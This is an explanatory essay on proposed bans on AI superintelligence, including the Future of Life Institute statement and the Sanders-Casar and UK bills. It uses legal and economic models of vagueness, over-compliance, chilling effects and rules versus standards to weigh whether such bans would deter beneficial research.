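# Would a Vague Ban on Superintelligence Deter Beneficial AI Work?

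## What a ban on superintelligence would forbid, and the fear that it would reach further

Superintelligence means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. In September 2026, Allison Mollenkamp still described both as theoretical in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But that same month, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

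A ban on superintelligence would make it illegal to build AI that is far more capable than people. Campaigners want one because they believe nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and they fear harms ranging from mass loss of work to human extinction. Critics reply that legislators cannot define superintelligence precisely enough to forbid it, and that a loosely worded ban would also stop or deter medical research, investment and ordinary software.

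### From an open letter to two bills

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The call for a ban took its present form in October 2025, in the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Statement calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

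The rest of the text is a short preamble that defines superintelligence and grants that AI tools may greatly improve health and prosperity. The drafters did not specify who would judge the scientific consensus, how to measure public support, or when research becomes "development".

The letter's brevity helped it attract an unusual mix of signatories. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, signed, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called the signatories the broadest group ever to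 sign an open letter on AI safety. The count has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 names from a parallel petition.

In a poll of Americans that the institute published at the same time, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which makes the finding weaker than it sounds.

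Two details in Hardin's press release matter for the argument about wording. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, is quoted as saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The press release also defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, where the Statement has *essentially all*. A machine could pass the looser test years before it passed the stricter one. This slip has no legal consequences in a petition, but in a statute it could decide which laboratories have to close.

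Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, described it as "forthcoming legislation", and they unveiled the bill on 23 September. Unlike the Statement's prohibition, the bill's would be permanent, and the bill would also temporarily pause other advanced AI. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules.

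The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament on 8 September. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill, says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it drafted the text with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, as a first step towards an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government declined. Sobel is a backbencher using a procedure that allows a short speech in favour of a new law. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills of this sort very rarely become law.

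Neither bill is likely to pass as it stands, but their wording may still matter because smaller measures could borrow from it. According to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the British government was already "exploring" action on national security risks. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might vote for it. When an interviewer asked how that would work, Casar pointed back to the September bill, as Del Schlangen recounts in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

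### The objection

Dean Ball argued against a ban before either bill existed. He is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Late in 2025 he debated Tegmark on a podcast. Shapira, the podcast's host, transcribed the debate in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball complained that both the ban and the thing banned are "nebulous". Airlines and drug makers work under requirements set by law, so a ban on superintelligence would also have to be a law, and that law would need a definition. Ball thought any definition that enough people could agree on would end up "banning many things that we would want". As an example, Ball described a system that has largely solved mathematics, made a century of progress in some sciences in five or ten years, and reasons about law and writes code better than any person. It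 also speeds up AI research, because computer science is one of the fields in which it can run experiments. Ball guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 and would not pose the dangers that worry Tegmark.

Ball also worried about where legislators would draw the line. He expected them to allow the next model and forbid the one after that because it seemed too frightening. In his view, this would stop researchers from learning whether superintelligence is safe, because they can learn that only by building at least large parts of it and testing them under constraint. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that work, and Ball thought its monopoly would also be dangerous.

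This is a prediction about how a law would be drafted, and Ball had no draft to test it on. Tegmark answered that a law need not define superintelligence at all. Ball did not oppose every rule, and he accepted that improbable but enormous harms are a standard case for public policy that goes beyond suing companies afterwards. The mathematics example is forceful because the abilities tend to occur together. A system good enough at science to transform medicine will probably also be good at AI research, which is the ability that frightens people.

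One item in the bundle also seems to have arrived before Ball's date. When Sanders and Casar presented their bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen argues in Reason that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already run, because it would also restrict traits that could lead to superintelligence.

Daniel Castro's objection is broader and has less to do with wording. Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement on the day of the sponsors' announcement (ITIF, 2026). He argues that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He regards these benefits as already tangible and many of the worst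 risks as speculative, and he wants safety work to continue alongside development. He adds that China would not stop because the United States had.

Most of these objections would remain even if Congress worded the ban perfectly. China's response does not depend on how precise the American definition is, and a cure that only a superintelligence could find would be lost under even the clearest ban. Castro mainly argues that superintelligence itself is worth having. His statement is relevant to spillover only where he treats the bill as a "sweeping ban on future advances", which would include advances well short of superintelligence.

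Gary Marcus's objections are harder for the bill's supporters to dismiss, because he shares much of their outlook. A cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, he told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years. Yet Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the proposal within hours. He wrote that a permanent and unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI was "too broad" and would leave the United States behind. He also thought the proposal was naive about benchmarking, which means measuring what an AI system can do, and would give authoritarians room "to play games with the rules". These last two complaints are about wording. If nobody can measure reliably whether a system exceeds human ability, the official who decides has wide discretion,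 and a developer cannot predict the decision.

Castro and Marcus both wrote on 3 September, when the sponsors had released only a summary of the bill. That summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, states that no one may "develop or deploy" superintelligent systems. Marcus added the word "research". He may have read too much into the summary, though a university lawyer might read it the same way.

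Others close to the cause also hesitated. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. The Statement's organisers also say they want AI tools for health, energy and education. Supporters and critics therefore agree, at least in public, that losing such work would be bad, but they disagree about whether a ban would cause that loss and how much of it would be acceptable.

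### Prohibited work and chilled work

The critics' complaints conflate several problems that a simple example can separate. Suppose a town council, worried about children being bitten, puts up a "No dangerous dogs" sign in the park. The sign suffers from *vagueness*, a law's failure to make clear what it covers. The owner of a large, placid Labrador cannot tell whether the dog is banned.

Now suppose the council replaces it with a sign that reads "No dogs." Everybody understands this sign, but it suffers from *overbreadth*, which means that a law covers more than its purpose requires, whether or not its wording is clear. The new sign keeps out even a harmless old terrier.

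The Labrador's owner reads the first sign, worries about the fine and stays at home, although the park warden would have let the dog in. This is a *chilling effect*, in which people give up a lawful activity because they fear that someone will treat it as unlawful. The council's second sign does ban the terrier, so keeping that dog out is not a chilling effect.

*Spillover* means all the beneficial work lost, by either route, that a ban was not meant to stop. If the council had tried each sign for a month, the spillover would include the walks missed by both the Labrador and the terrier. A biting dog's missed walks would not count, because the signs were meant to keep such dogs out.

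The two losses have different remedies. The council can help the Labrador's owner by explaining the ban, for example with a list of breeds or a warden who answers questions at the gate. Explanation won't help the terrier's owner, who already understood the sign, so the council has to narrow the ban or decide that the loss is acceptable. Fixing the vagueness can also make the overbreadth worse. Changing "No dangerous dogs" to "No dogs" removes all the vagueness but bans every harmless dog too. Similarly, a legislature told only that its bill is unclear may respond with a clearer bill that forbids more.

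Losses from deterrence are also harder to see than losses from the prohibition itself. A careful reader can find much of what a law prohibits in its text, but when fear of the law keeps people from starting a project, the lost work leaves hardly any trace, because there is nothing to prosecute.

Whether a ban would cover Ball's mathematical system depends on a few words in the definition. Under the 2025 Statement's test, a system must beat all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A machine that excels at mathematics, science, law and code might still be poor at teaching a child or calming an angry customer, so it probably falls outside. If the company paying for it drops the project because it can't be sure, the loss is a chilling effect. The doubt grows under the press release's wording, which has "most" in place of "essentially all". The sponsors' summary of the American bill sets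 a lower bar again, requiring only that a system match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Ball's system almost certainly meets that test, so its developer would face a clear prohibition rather than uncertainty.

It is also hard to ban superintelligence without restricting beneficial work because much AI research is *dual-use*, meaning that people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a method that lets AI run its own experiments might speed up the search for a drug or the building of a more powerful AI, and the researchers who invent it cannot control how others use it.

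The other feature is *recklessness*, which means going ahead despite a substantial risk that a reasonable person would not have taken. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend is reckless even without wanting a crash. Schlangen points out that the American bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A laboratory with no wish to build superintelligence therefore could not rely on its good intentions. It would have to judge how likely its work was to violate the ban, which is difficult when the ban's scope is unclear.

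## How an unclear prohibition deters lawful work

A laboratory that can't tell whether a ban covers its work must decide how far to take the work and whether to start now or wait until the law is clearer. Economists modeled both decisions long before anyone proposed banning superintelligence, and their models need little adapting.

### How far to go

Economic models of law often assume that everybody knows what the law requires. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) drops that assumption, and a companion paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), works through the mathematics.

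They imagine someone choosing a level of activity, x. For a railway, x might be the risk that sparks from its engines set fire to nearby fields. For an AI laboratory, it might be how much independence the laboratory gives a system that runs its own experiments. B(x) is the private benefit of the activity, F(x) is the chance of a penalty, and both rise with x. In the simplest version the penalty is a fixed amount, D, and the actor picks x to make this as large as possible:

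B(x) − F(x)D

To find the best x, consider one more small step. It adds B'(x) to the benefit, where the mark after the B means the rate of change. It also raises the chance of a penalty by F'(x), which adds F'(x)D to the expected penalty. The actor keeps going while the step brings in more than it costs, and stops where the two are equal:

B'(x) = F'(x)D

This condition depends on how quickly the chance of a penalty rises, not on the overall chance, F(x). The faster it rises, the more the actor can lower it by holding back a little.

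Suppose a laboratory can build up to 80 units of independence into a research system. Each unit is worth £1 million to the laboratory, and the penalty for crossing the legal line is £80 million. If the laboratory knows that the line is at 50 units, it stops at 50. In the other rows below, it knows only a range in which the line falls and considers every point in that range equally likely.

| Where the laboratory thinks the line is | Expected penalty added by each unit inside the range | Where it stops | Expected profit |
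|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | none until the line | 50 | £50 million |
| Between 40 and 60 | £4 million | 40 | £40 million |
| Between 20 and 80 | £1.33 million | 20 | £20 million |
| Between 0 and 100 | £0.8 million | 80 | £16 million |

The laboratory's best guess is that the legal limit is 50, but it could be anywhere from 40 to 60. Each unit of work inside that range earns £1 million and adds £4 million to the expected penalty, so the laboratory stops at 40. If a court later sets the limit at 50, the laboratory has given up ten units of lawful work. If the range is instead 20 to 80, the best guess is still 50, but the loss rises to thirty units. Avoiding more than the law requires is called *over-compliance*.

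When the range runs from 0 to 100, the laboratory does the opposite. Giving up a unit lowers the chance of the penalty by only one percentage point, which is worth £0.8 million, less than the unit earns. The laboratory therefore takes all 80 units and accepts an 80% chance of the penalty. For a ban on superintelligence, this would be a worse failure than over-compliance, because the law would no longer restrain the work it was written to stop.

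Calfee and Craswell measure over-compliance against the level of activity that is best for society. They show that people may over-comply even when courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, because stepping just over the line brings the whole penalty, while staying a little too far inside it loses only a little benefit. Earlier writers had suggested that legal mistakes affect behaviour only if courts lean one way.

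Whether uncertainty causes over-compliance therefore depends partly on how the penalty is structured. Calfee and Craswell also consider a penalty that starts at zero for the slightest violation and grows with the extra harm. With this penalty, uncertainty never causes over-compliance. People instead tend to do too much of the activity, because they may escape liability.

Legislators who fear extinction are unlikely to start the penalty at zero, but a high fixed penalty is hard to get right. In the model, the best fixed fine equals the extra harm from one more step at the ideal level of activity, divided by the extra chance of punishment that the step brings. The fine therefore depends on the harm from one more step by a borderline project, which may be tiny compared with the harm from a runaway superintelligence. A single fine set to frighten the people who might build a superintelligence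 will probably be much too large for borderline projects. Nobody could calculate the right fine confidently either, since it depends on the dangers of machines that nobody has built.

Greater uncertainty can also cost a firm a good deal of profit even if the firm adjusts its behaviour only slightly, up or down. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find this when regulators concentrate on the worst violations, or when sanctions grow with the violation. A firm is then in serious trouble if it falls far short of the legal requirement, but earns no reward for far exceeding it. They think this helps explain why big corporations lobby for clearer rules and will even accept less favourable ones to get them.

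The table has the same pattern, although its penalty is fixed. Expected profit falls as the range widens, even in the last row, where the laboratory does more work than before. With start-up costs of £30 million, the laboratory would still open if it thought the line lay between 40 and 60, but not if it thought the line lay between 20 and 80.

### Whether to wait

Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) examines when a firm should make an investment it can't reverse, given that useful information is on its way. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) develops the subject at book length.

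Imagine a project that costs £10 million. It returns £15 million if it is lawful and nothing if the law turns out to forbid it. The firm thinks there is an 80% chance that the project is lawful, and it discounts money by 10% a year, so that £1.10 next year is worth £1 today. Investing now is worth, on average,

0.8 × 15 − 10 = £2 million.

The alternative is to wait a year, when the law will be clear. There is an 80% chance that the firm will then go ahead and make £5 million. Otherwise it spends nothing. Waiting is worth

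0.8 × 5 / 1.1 = £3.64 million.

So the firm waits, even though investing today would be profitable on average. Waiting costs the firm £0.36 million, because an expected gain of £4 million arrives a year late. But it also avoids a 20% chance of losing the £10 million, which is an expected loss of £2 million. Bernanke's general rule is likewise that a firm should commit only if delay costs more than the chance of discovering a mistake multiplied by the size of the mistake.

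If p is the chance that the project is lawful, the firm is indifferent between starting now and waiting when 15p − 10 = 5p/1.1, which gives a p of about 95.7%. If it couldn't wait, it would need to be only 66.7% sure. When p is between those figures, the project has a positive expected value, but the firm still puts it off.

In this example, the risk of wasting the investment is enough to make the firm wait, even though nobody is fined or imprisoned. The calculation uses plain averages, so the result doesn't depend on the firm being averse to risk. At 80% confidence, the lawful return would have to more than double, from £15 million to £37.5 million, before the firm stopped waiting. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel likewise find that under reasonable assumptions a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

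Bernanke applies the argument to a country that imports energy after exporters have formed a cartel. Investors can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, and the right choice depends on how long the cartel lasts. They may buy neither, even though both look better than leaving the money idle. An AI company choosing between one broad system and several narrow ones is in a similar position if it can't tell whether a ban will cover general-purpose systems. It may be wise to build nothing until it knows.

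Firms have less reason to wait when their spending is easy to reverse. A firm that rents computers by the hour can stop renting them, so it has less reason to wait than a firm that is about to build a data centre. Competition also makes waiting expensive. If a year's delay let a rival in and cut the lawful return from £15 million to less than £12.75 million, the firm in the example would invest at once. AI companies release new models every few months, so many of them probably face delay costs well above the example's 10%.

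The other condition is that the firm expects clarification soon enough to be worth waiting for. Bernanke notes that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon gives nobody a reason to postpone investment. In the example, the firm would wait up to seven years for clarity, but would invest now if it expected to wait eight. A ban that stays vague indefinitely therefore causes less *delay* than one that a regulator has promised to clarify next spring. The penalties under an indefinitely vague ban still deter people, as in Calfee and Craswell's model.

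The argument may not apply to research in the same way. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, observe that a drug company can't find out whether a drug works by waiting, because it has to run the trials. In their model, this kind of uncertainty can make firms invest sooner, because a firm that starts a project can learn from it and drop it if the results are bad. They offer this as one reason American spending on research and development has held steady or risen as a share of GDP in most recessions since the Second World War. The amount spent still tends to rise and fall with the economy, but less closely than spending on buildings and equipment.

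Doubt about whether a method works can encourage a laboratory to run the experiment, since it has no other way to find out, but doubt about whether the method is lawful usually encourages it to wait and see what happens to somebody else. An AI project faces both kinds of doubt, so their combined effect could be to encourage the work or to deter it. If only a court case will settle what the ban means, each laboratory would rather that another one became the test case. When they all hold back, no case arises and the legal doubt persists.

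### Who bears the loss

The losses described so far fall only on the firm, and a legislature might not care much about them. The larger worry is that a firm or researcher bears the whole penalty while other people receive most of the benefit of the work.

Suppose a tool for screening drugs would earn its maker £2 million and save patients and hospitals £20 million. An expected penalty of £3 million is enough to stop the maker. The patients would gladly cover the missing £1 million, but they don't know they are the ones who would benefit, and the maker has no way to bill them. The gap between what the maker earns and what others gain is wider in academic research, where a scientist may publish a method that thousands of people use for free.

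The same gap is also an argument for a ban. A company that builds a dangerous system keeps the profits but bears only a small part of the harm from any catastrophe, so without a law it would take too much risk. An unclear ban corrects that incentive for dangerous projects, but it also further discourages useful projects that resemble them.

Lawyers make a similar argument about speech. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) describes Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) as still the leading account of the chilling effect. Schauer starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Even people who are sure that their conduct is lawful face the risk that a court will decide otherwise, and rational people will sometimes give up the conduct to avoid that risk. Clear wording doesn't remove this risk completely, because a court can get the facts wrong even when the law is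 clear.

Schauer distinguishes "benign deterrence", which keeps people from doing what the law forbids, from the "invidious" chilling of conduct the law protects. In a 1964 libel case, the US Supreme Court worried that critics of public officials would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" if they had to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, Justice Elena Kagan, as quoted in Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect*, wrote that innocent speakers might stay silent because they fear that they will misjudge the legal line, that a court will misjudge it, or that they will face legal bills whatever the verdict. Similarly, a laboratory that spent two years in court would lose that time and have to pay its lawyers even if it won.

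American courts sometimes strike down laws for chilling speech, but a laboratory could not count on similar help. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026), in *Chill*, report that outside free speech, courts have very rarely struck down an otherwise valid law because of its chilling effect. They defend the special treatment of speech partly because speech benefits society as well as the speaker, and much the same could be said of medical research.

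The comparison with speech is weak in one respect. Courts can mistakenly punish the innocent or clear the guilty, and Schauer favours protecting the innocent because he places an exceptionally high value on speech. Supporters of a ban would reply that wrongly clearing a superintelligence project could be disastrous and irreversible. Someone who accepts that will tolerate deterring a good deal of research to avoid it. The models can predict how much work people give up, but they can't show which mistake is worse.

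### Prison, caution and weak enforcement

Fines and prison sentences affect different people. A company can weigh a fine against its profits and can pay an employee's fine, but it cannot serve an employee's prison sentence. The employee also receives little of the profit. An engineer who would pay £5 million to stay out of prison and expects a £20,000 bonus from a project would refuse to work on it if the chance of prison were above 0.4%. If a few people with rare skills also refuse, the project stops even though the company wanted to go ahead.

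Personal risk aversion adds to this. A risk-averse person dislikes even a fair gamble, and would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of ruin. Calfee and Craswell prove that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to over-comply when violators must pay for all the harm they cause, and the same will usually be true of a fixed penalty. A researcher has only one career, so they can't spread their risks the way a company with many projects can.

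In theory, weak enforcement deters less lawful work. If q is the chance that anybody enforces the ban, the stopping condition becomes B'(x) = qF'(x)D, so a small q lowers the expected penalty. The laboratory described earlier, which thought the line lay between 40 and 60, would do better to go straight to 80 if it saw less than an even chance of enforcement. It would then carry out the lawful work, but also the unlawful work that the ban was meant to stop.

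It takes a much smaller chance of enforcement to make a firm delay a project than to make it abandon one. In the investment example, the firm delays if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above about 4.3%, assuming that enforcement would cost it the whole investment and that waiting a year would settle the matter. A weakly enforced ban might therefore postpone many projects that it would not stop.

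Penney doubts that people calculate as these models assume. He cites a large body of psychological research finding that people often don't know the law and don't weigh costs and benefits as the theory requires. One review of the evidence on crime found the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible". This is a serious objection to applying the models to individuals, but it is weaker for an AI company with a legal department, which is about as close to the calculating actor they assume as one is likely to find.

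Penney also found evidence of chilling where people had no apparent legal risk to weigh. He tracked visits to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Average monthly views fell by 19.5%, although reading the articles was legal and the press had reported no arrests for it. Penney explains the drop by arguing that uncertain people follow what they think others consider acceptable. If he is right, a researcher might abandon a topic because colleagues have begun to treat it as disreputable, and would not return just because prosecution was unlikely.

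### Who holds back most

A vague ban seems especially likely to deter academics. They keep little of the value of their discoveries, but they personally risk prison or a ruined career. They can often switch to a safer topic and lose little themselves, even if others lose valuable work as a result. Their universities may make them more cautious still.

A vague ban could deter small firms more than large ones in some ways and less in others. A legal opinion costs roughly the same whether the project is worth £100,000 or £100 million, so it can use up a small project's profit. A start-up may also run out of money while it waits for the law to be clarified, which would end the project. But a company with £2 million can't pay an £80 million fine, and its owners can lose only what they invested, so the fine may deter them less than it deters a rich competitor. That limit on their losses doesn't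 protect them from criminal penalties.

The largest AI companies have the most to gain from continuing, and they can afford lawyers to work out what the law allows. They are also the obvious targets for a prosecutor, so it doesn't follow from the models that they will take the legal risk. Still, an unclear ban could easily drive out a cautious university group before it slowed a company racing to build the most powerful AI system. The ban would then change how much work gets done and leave a larger share of it to people who are comfortable with risk.

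A vague ban would deter many people little or not at all. Someone whose work is nowhere near any plausible line wouldn't reduce their legal risk by doing less of it, so F'(x) is close to zero and even an enormous penalty wouldn't change what they do. A company that makes software to spot diseased wheat in photographs should be in this position, as long as the ban's wording makes that clear.

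## Precise rules or general standards

Makers of crop-disease software can ignore a ban on superintelligence only if they can tell that it doesn't apply to them. Lawmakers can write the ban as a *rule*, a legal test whose content they fix before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour. Or they can write it as a *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and leave courts to decide later, case by case, what it requires.

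Montana tried a standard in the late 1990s, when daytime drivers only had to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, cites research that found imprudent driving increased because people didn't know what the law meant. The police had more confrontations with drivers, and the courts had to handle a large number of disputed tickets. Korobkin would also expect such a law to make cautious drivers go much slower than safety requires.

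### What each one costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards and who bears them. A rule usually costs more to write because the drafters have to think through the possible cases in advance. A standard costs more to use because everyone who wants to obey it has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to resolve the cases that the drafters did not.

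For example, a legislature can quickly forbid the release of "hazardous" substances into the water supply, but each factory must then find out whether its own waste qualifies. If the law lists the substances, the government does that research once.

The choice therefore depends on how often people need to know what the law requires. Suppose a rule about AI research costs £3.8 million more to draft than a standard, and saves each project £19,000 in legal and technical advice. The rule pays for itself after 200 projects. If it lasts five years, 40 projects a year are enough, but if new technology makes it obsolete in six months, there must be projects at a rate of 400 a year. Income tax is the extreme case, since a single provision may apply to billions of transactions.

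Kaplow (1997) argues in *General Characteristics of Rules* that when it is expensive to find out how the law treats an activity, people who would gain little from it may give it up without asking, and people who would gain a lot may go ahead anyway. Only those in between pay to find out. Kaplow makes this point about very detailed laws, so an intricate rule could cause the same problem as a vague standard.

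The wording of a law also matters less than what people know about how courts will apply it. Kaplow treats a law that refers only to "hazardous" substances as essentially a rule if everyone expects courts to rely on a recent government study of dangerous substances. A public body that tested AI systems could make a vague ban more predictable in the same way, if laboratories knew that courts would follow its findings.

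### Catching too much and too little

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver imagines three laws to make airline pilots retire before they become dangerous. The first grounds every pilot at sixty. Everybody understands it, but it grounds many pilots who are still safe and may leave some unsafe ones flying. The second grounds anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", which is roughly what the lawmaker wants, but people will disagree about who poses such a risk. The third uses tables of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and much else. It may pick out the right pilots, but it is hard to use.

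Combining a precise rule with a general standard doesn't help much. If the law grounds pilots at sixty but exempts the "reasonably healthy", it becomes vague. If it instead exempts those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, it is clear, but the test has little to do with flying.

Lawyers also call an overbroad rule overinclusive. A rule is underinclusive when it allows conduct it should stop. Ehrlich and Posner observe in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) that overinclusion does little harm when the conduct it deters isn't worth much. Korobkin gives the example of a ban on leaving any rubbish in a park. It covers scraps that would rot harmlessly, but picnickers can easily take them home. Ehrlich and Posner add that overinclusion also does little harm when people can easily adapt. For example, a law that makes spoken contracts unenforceable does little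 damage if people can write theirs down.

A rule that mistakenly covered a drug-discovery system could do much more harm, because the system might save many lives. Its makers might be able to adapt easily if the rule only forbade the system to rewrite its own code, but they could not if the rule forbade it to be better at science than people are.

Precise rules can also be underinclusive. Korobkin imagines a night-time noise limit of 100 decibels, under which an inconsiderate neighbour can lawfully play music at 99 decibels a few inches from somebody's bed. Similarly, a developer could design a dangerous AI system to stay just under a published limit.

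A standard might not draw the line better than a rule. Kaplow points out that courts have limited time and money, and that a jury asked to decide someone's tax would produce something much cruder than the tax code. Korobkin replies that people who write rules in advance will always miss facts that turn out to matter. Korobkin's point seems stronger for superintelligence, since nobody drafting a ban has seen one. But a judge applying a standard would have to rely on expert witnesses, and AI experts disagree about almost everything the judge would need to know.

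### One rare event and many ordinary decisions

These considerations conflict for superintelligence. Building a superintelligence would be a rare and unprecedented event, so drafters can't confidently list the facts that would identify it. This favours a standard. But even if nobody ever broke the ban, thousands of researchers, companies and investors would have to understand it to decide whether their own projects were lawful, which favours a rule.

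The speed of AI development also favours a standard. If a legislature in 1990 had banned machines that played chess better than any person, the ban would now cover a phone app. As Korobkin explains, lawmakers must either spend resources updating a rule or let it fit its purpose less and less well. A standard such as "unreasonable risk" can remain in force unchanged while courts adapt how they apply it.

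However, a standard becomes clearer only as courts decide cases. Korobkin gives the example of a law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" flats. Once judges treat an earlier decision as settling that a flat without heating is uninhabitable, landlords have a rule about heating. A ban on superintelligence might go years without a prosecution. If the campaigners are right about the danger, a ruling on the first serious violation could also come too late to help. Cases about less advanced research might clarify the law sooner, if any laboratory risked becoming the test case.

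Psychological biases could either weaken or strengthen the deterrent. Korobkin describes a self-serving bias, which leads people to interpret unclear situations in their own favour. If researchers do this, a standard will deter less lawful work than the economic models predict, and more people will break the law without realising it. Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. A jury might therefore judge a laboratory too harshly after an accident, and a laboratory that expected this would be more cautious.

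### How vague a crime can be

Courts limit how far a legislature can rely on a standard when the penalty is criminal. Montana had replaced numerical speed limits with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. Police ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour, but the officer offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), Montana's Supreme Court struck down the law as too vague under the state's constitution, and the legislature went back to numerical limits.

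Under the US Constitution, the void-for-vagueness doctrine lets courts refuse to enforce a law that is too unclear. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court said a law must give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits. It must also guide the police, judges and juries well enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The Court worries more about vague laws that affect speech, which could matter if a ban covered publishing research.

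Richard Grayned himself lost on this point. After he took part in a demonstration outside a high school, the city prosecuted him for wilfully making a noise that disturbed lessons. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language". The justices found the question close, but thought the ordinance was clear enough because it applied only next to a school in session.

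In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause in a law that lengthened prison sentences for people with three previous convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. The clause counted a felony as violent if it presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply it, judges had to imagine an ordinary example of the crime rather than look at what the offender had done, estimate how risky that example was, and decide whether that was risky enough. The Court had tried to make sense of the clause in four earlier cases.

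In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down similar wording in a law used to deport immigrants. Deportation is a civil matter, but a majority of the justices refused to apply a more lenient test. Legislators therefore couldn't count on avoiding a vagueness challenge by replacing prison with severe civil penalties.

A ban on superintelligence could have the same defect as the law in *Johnson* if it asked jurors how dangerous some imagined future system would be. But the Court said in that case that it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. Prosecutors who had a laboratory's code, emails and test results would be dealing with real conduct, so a ban based on risk has a fair chance of surviving. A ban that only used the word "superintelligence" would be more likely to be struck down, because jurors would have to decide both how to measure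 superintelligence and what level counts.

American courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that businesses can be expected to consult the relevant law before they act, and may be able to ask the regulator what the law means. This reasoning fits large AI companies quite well, but it doesn't fit graduate students.

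### Whether recklessness can save a vague ban

In the same case, the Court accepted that a law can be less vague if prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind. It applied this idea in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which concerned drugs that closely resemble banned ones. Prosecutors had to show that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, or knew the features that brought it under the law.

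Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge, so it protects defendants less. But in American criminal law, recklessness usually requires awareness of the risk, so an engineer who honestly saw no chance of creating a superintelligence would have a defence.

Even so, requiring recklessness can't make up for a missing definition. A driver can knowingly risk hitting a pedestrian because everyone knows what a pedestrian is. If nobody agrees on what counts as superintelligence, it's unclear what risk an engineer has to be aware of. The requirement might also discourage careful record-keeping, since prosecutors could use a memo about the worst a project could do as evidence that whoever wrote it knew of the danger.

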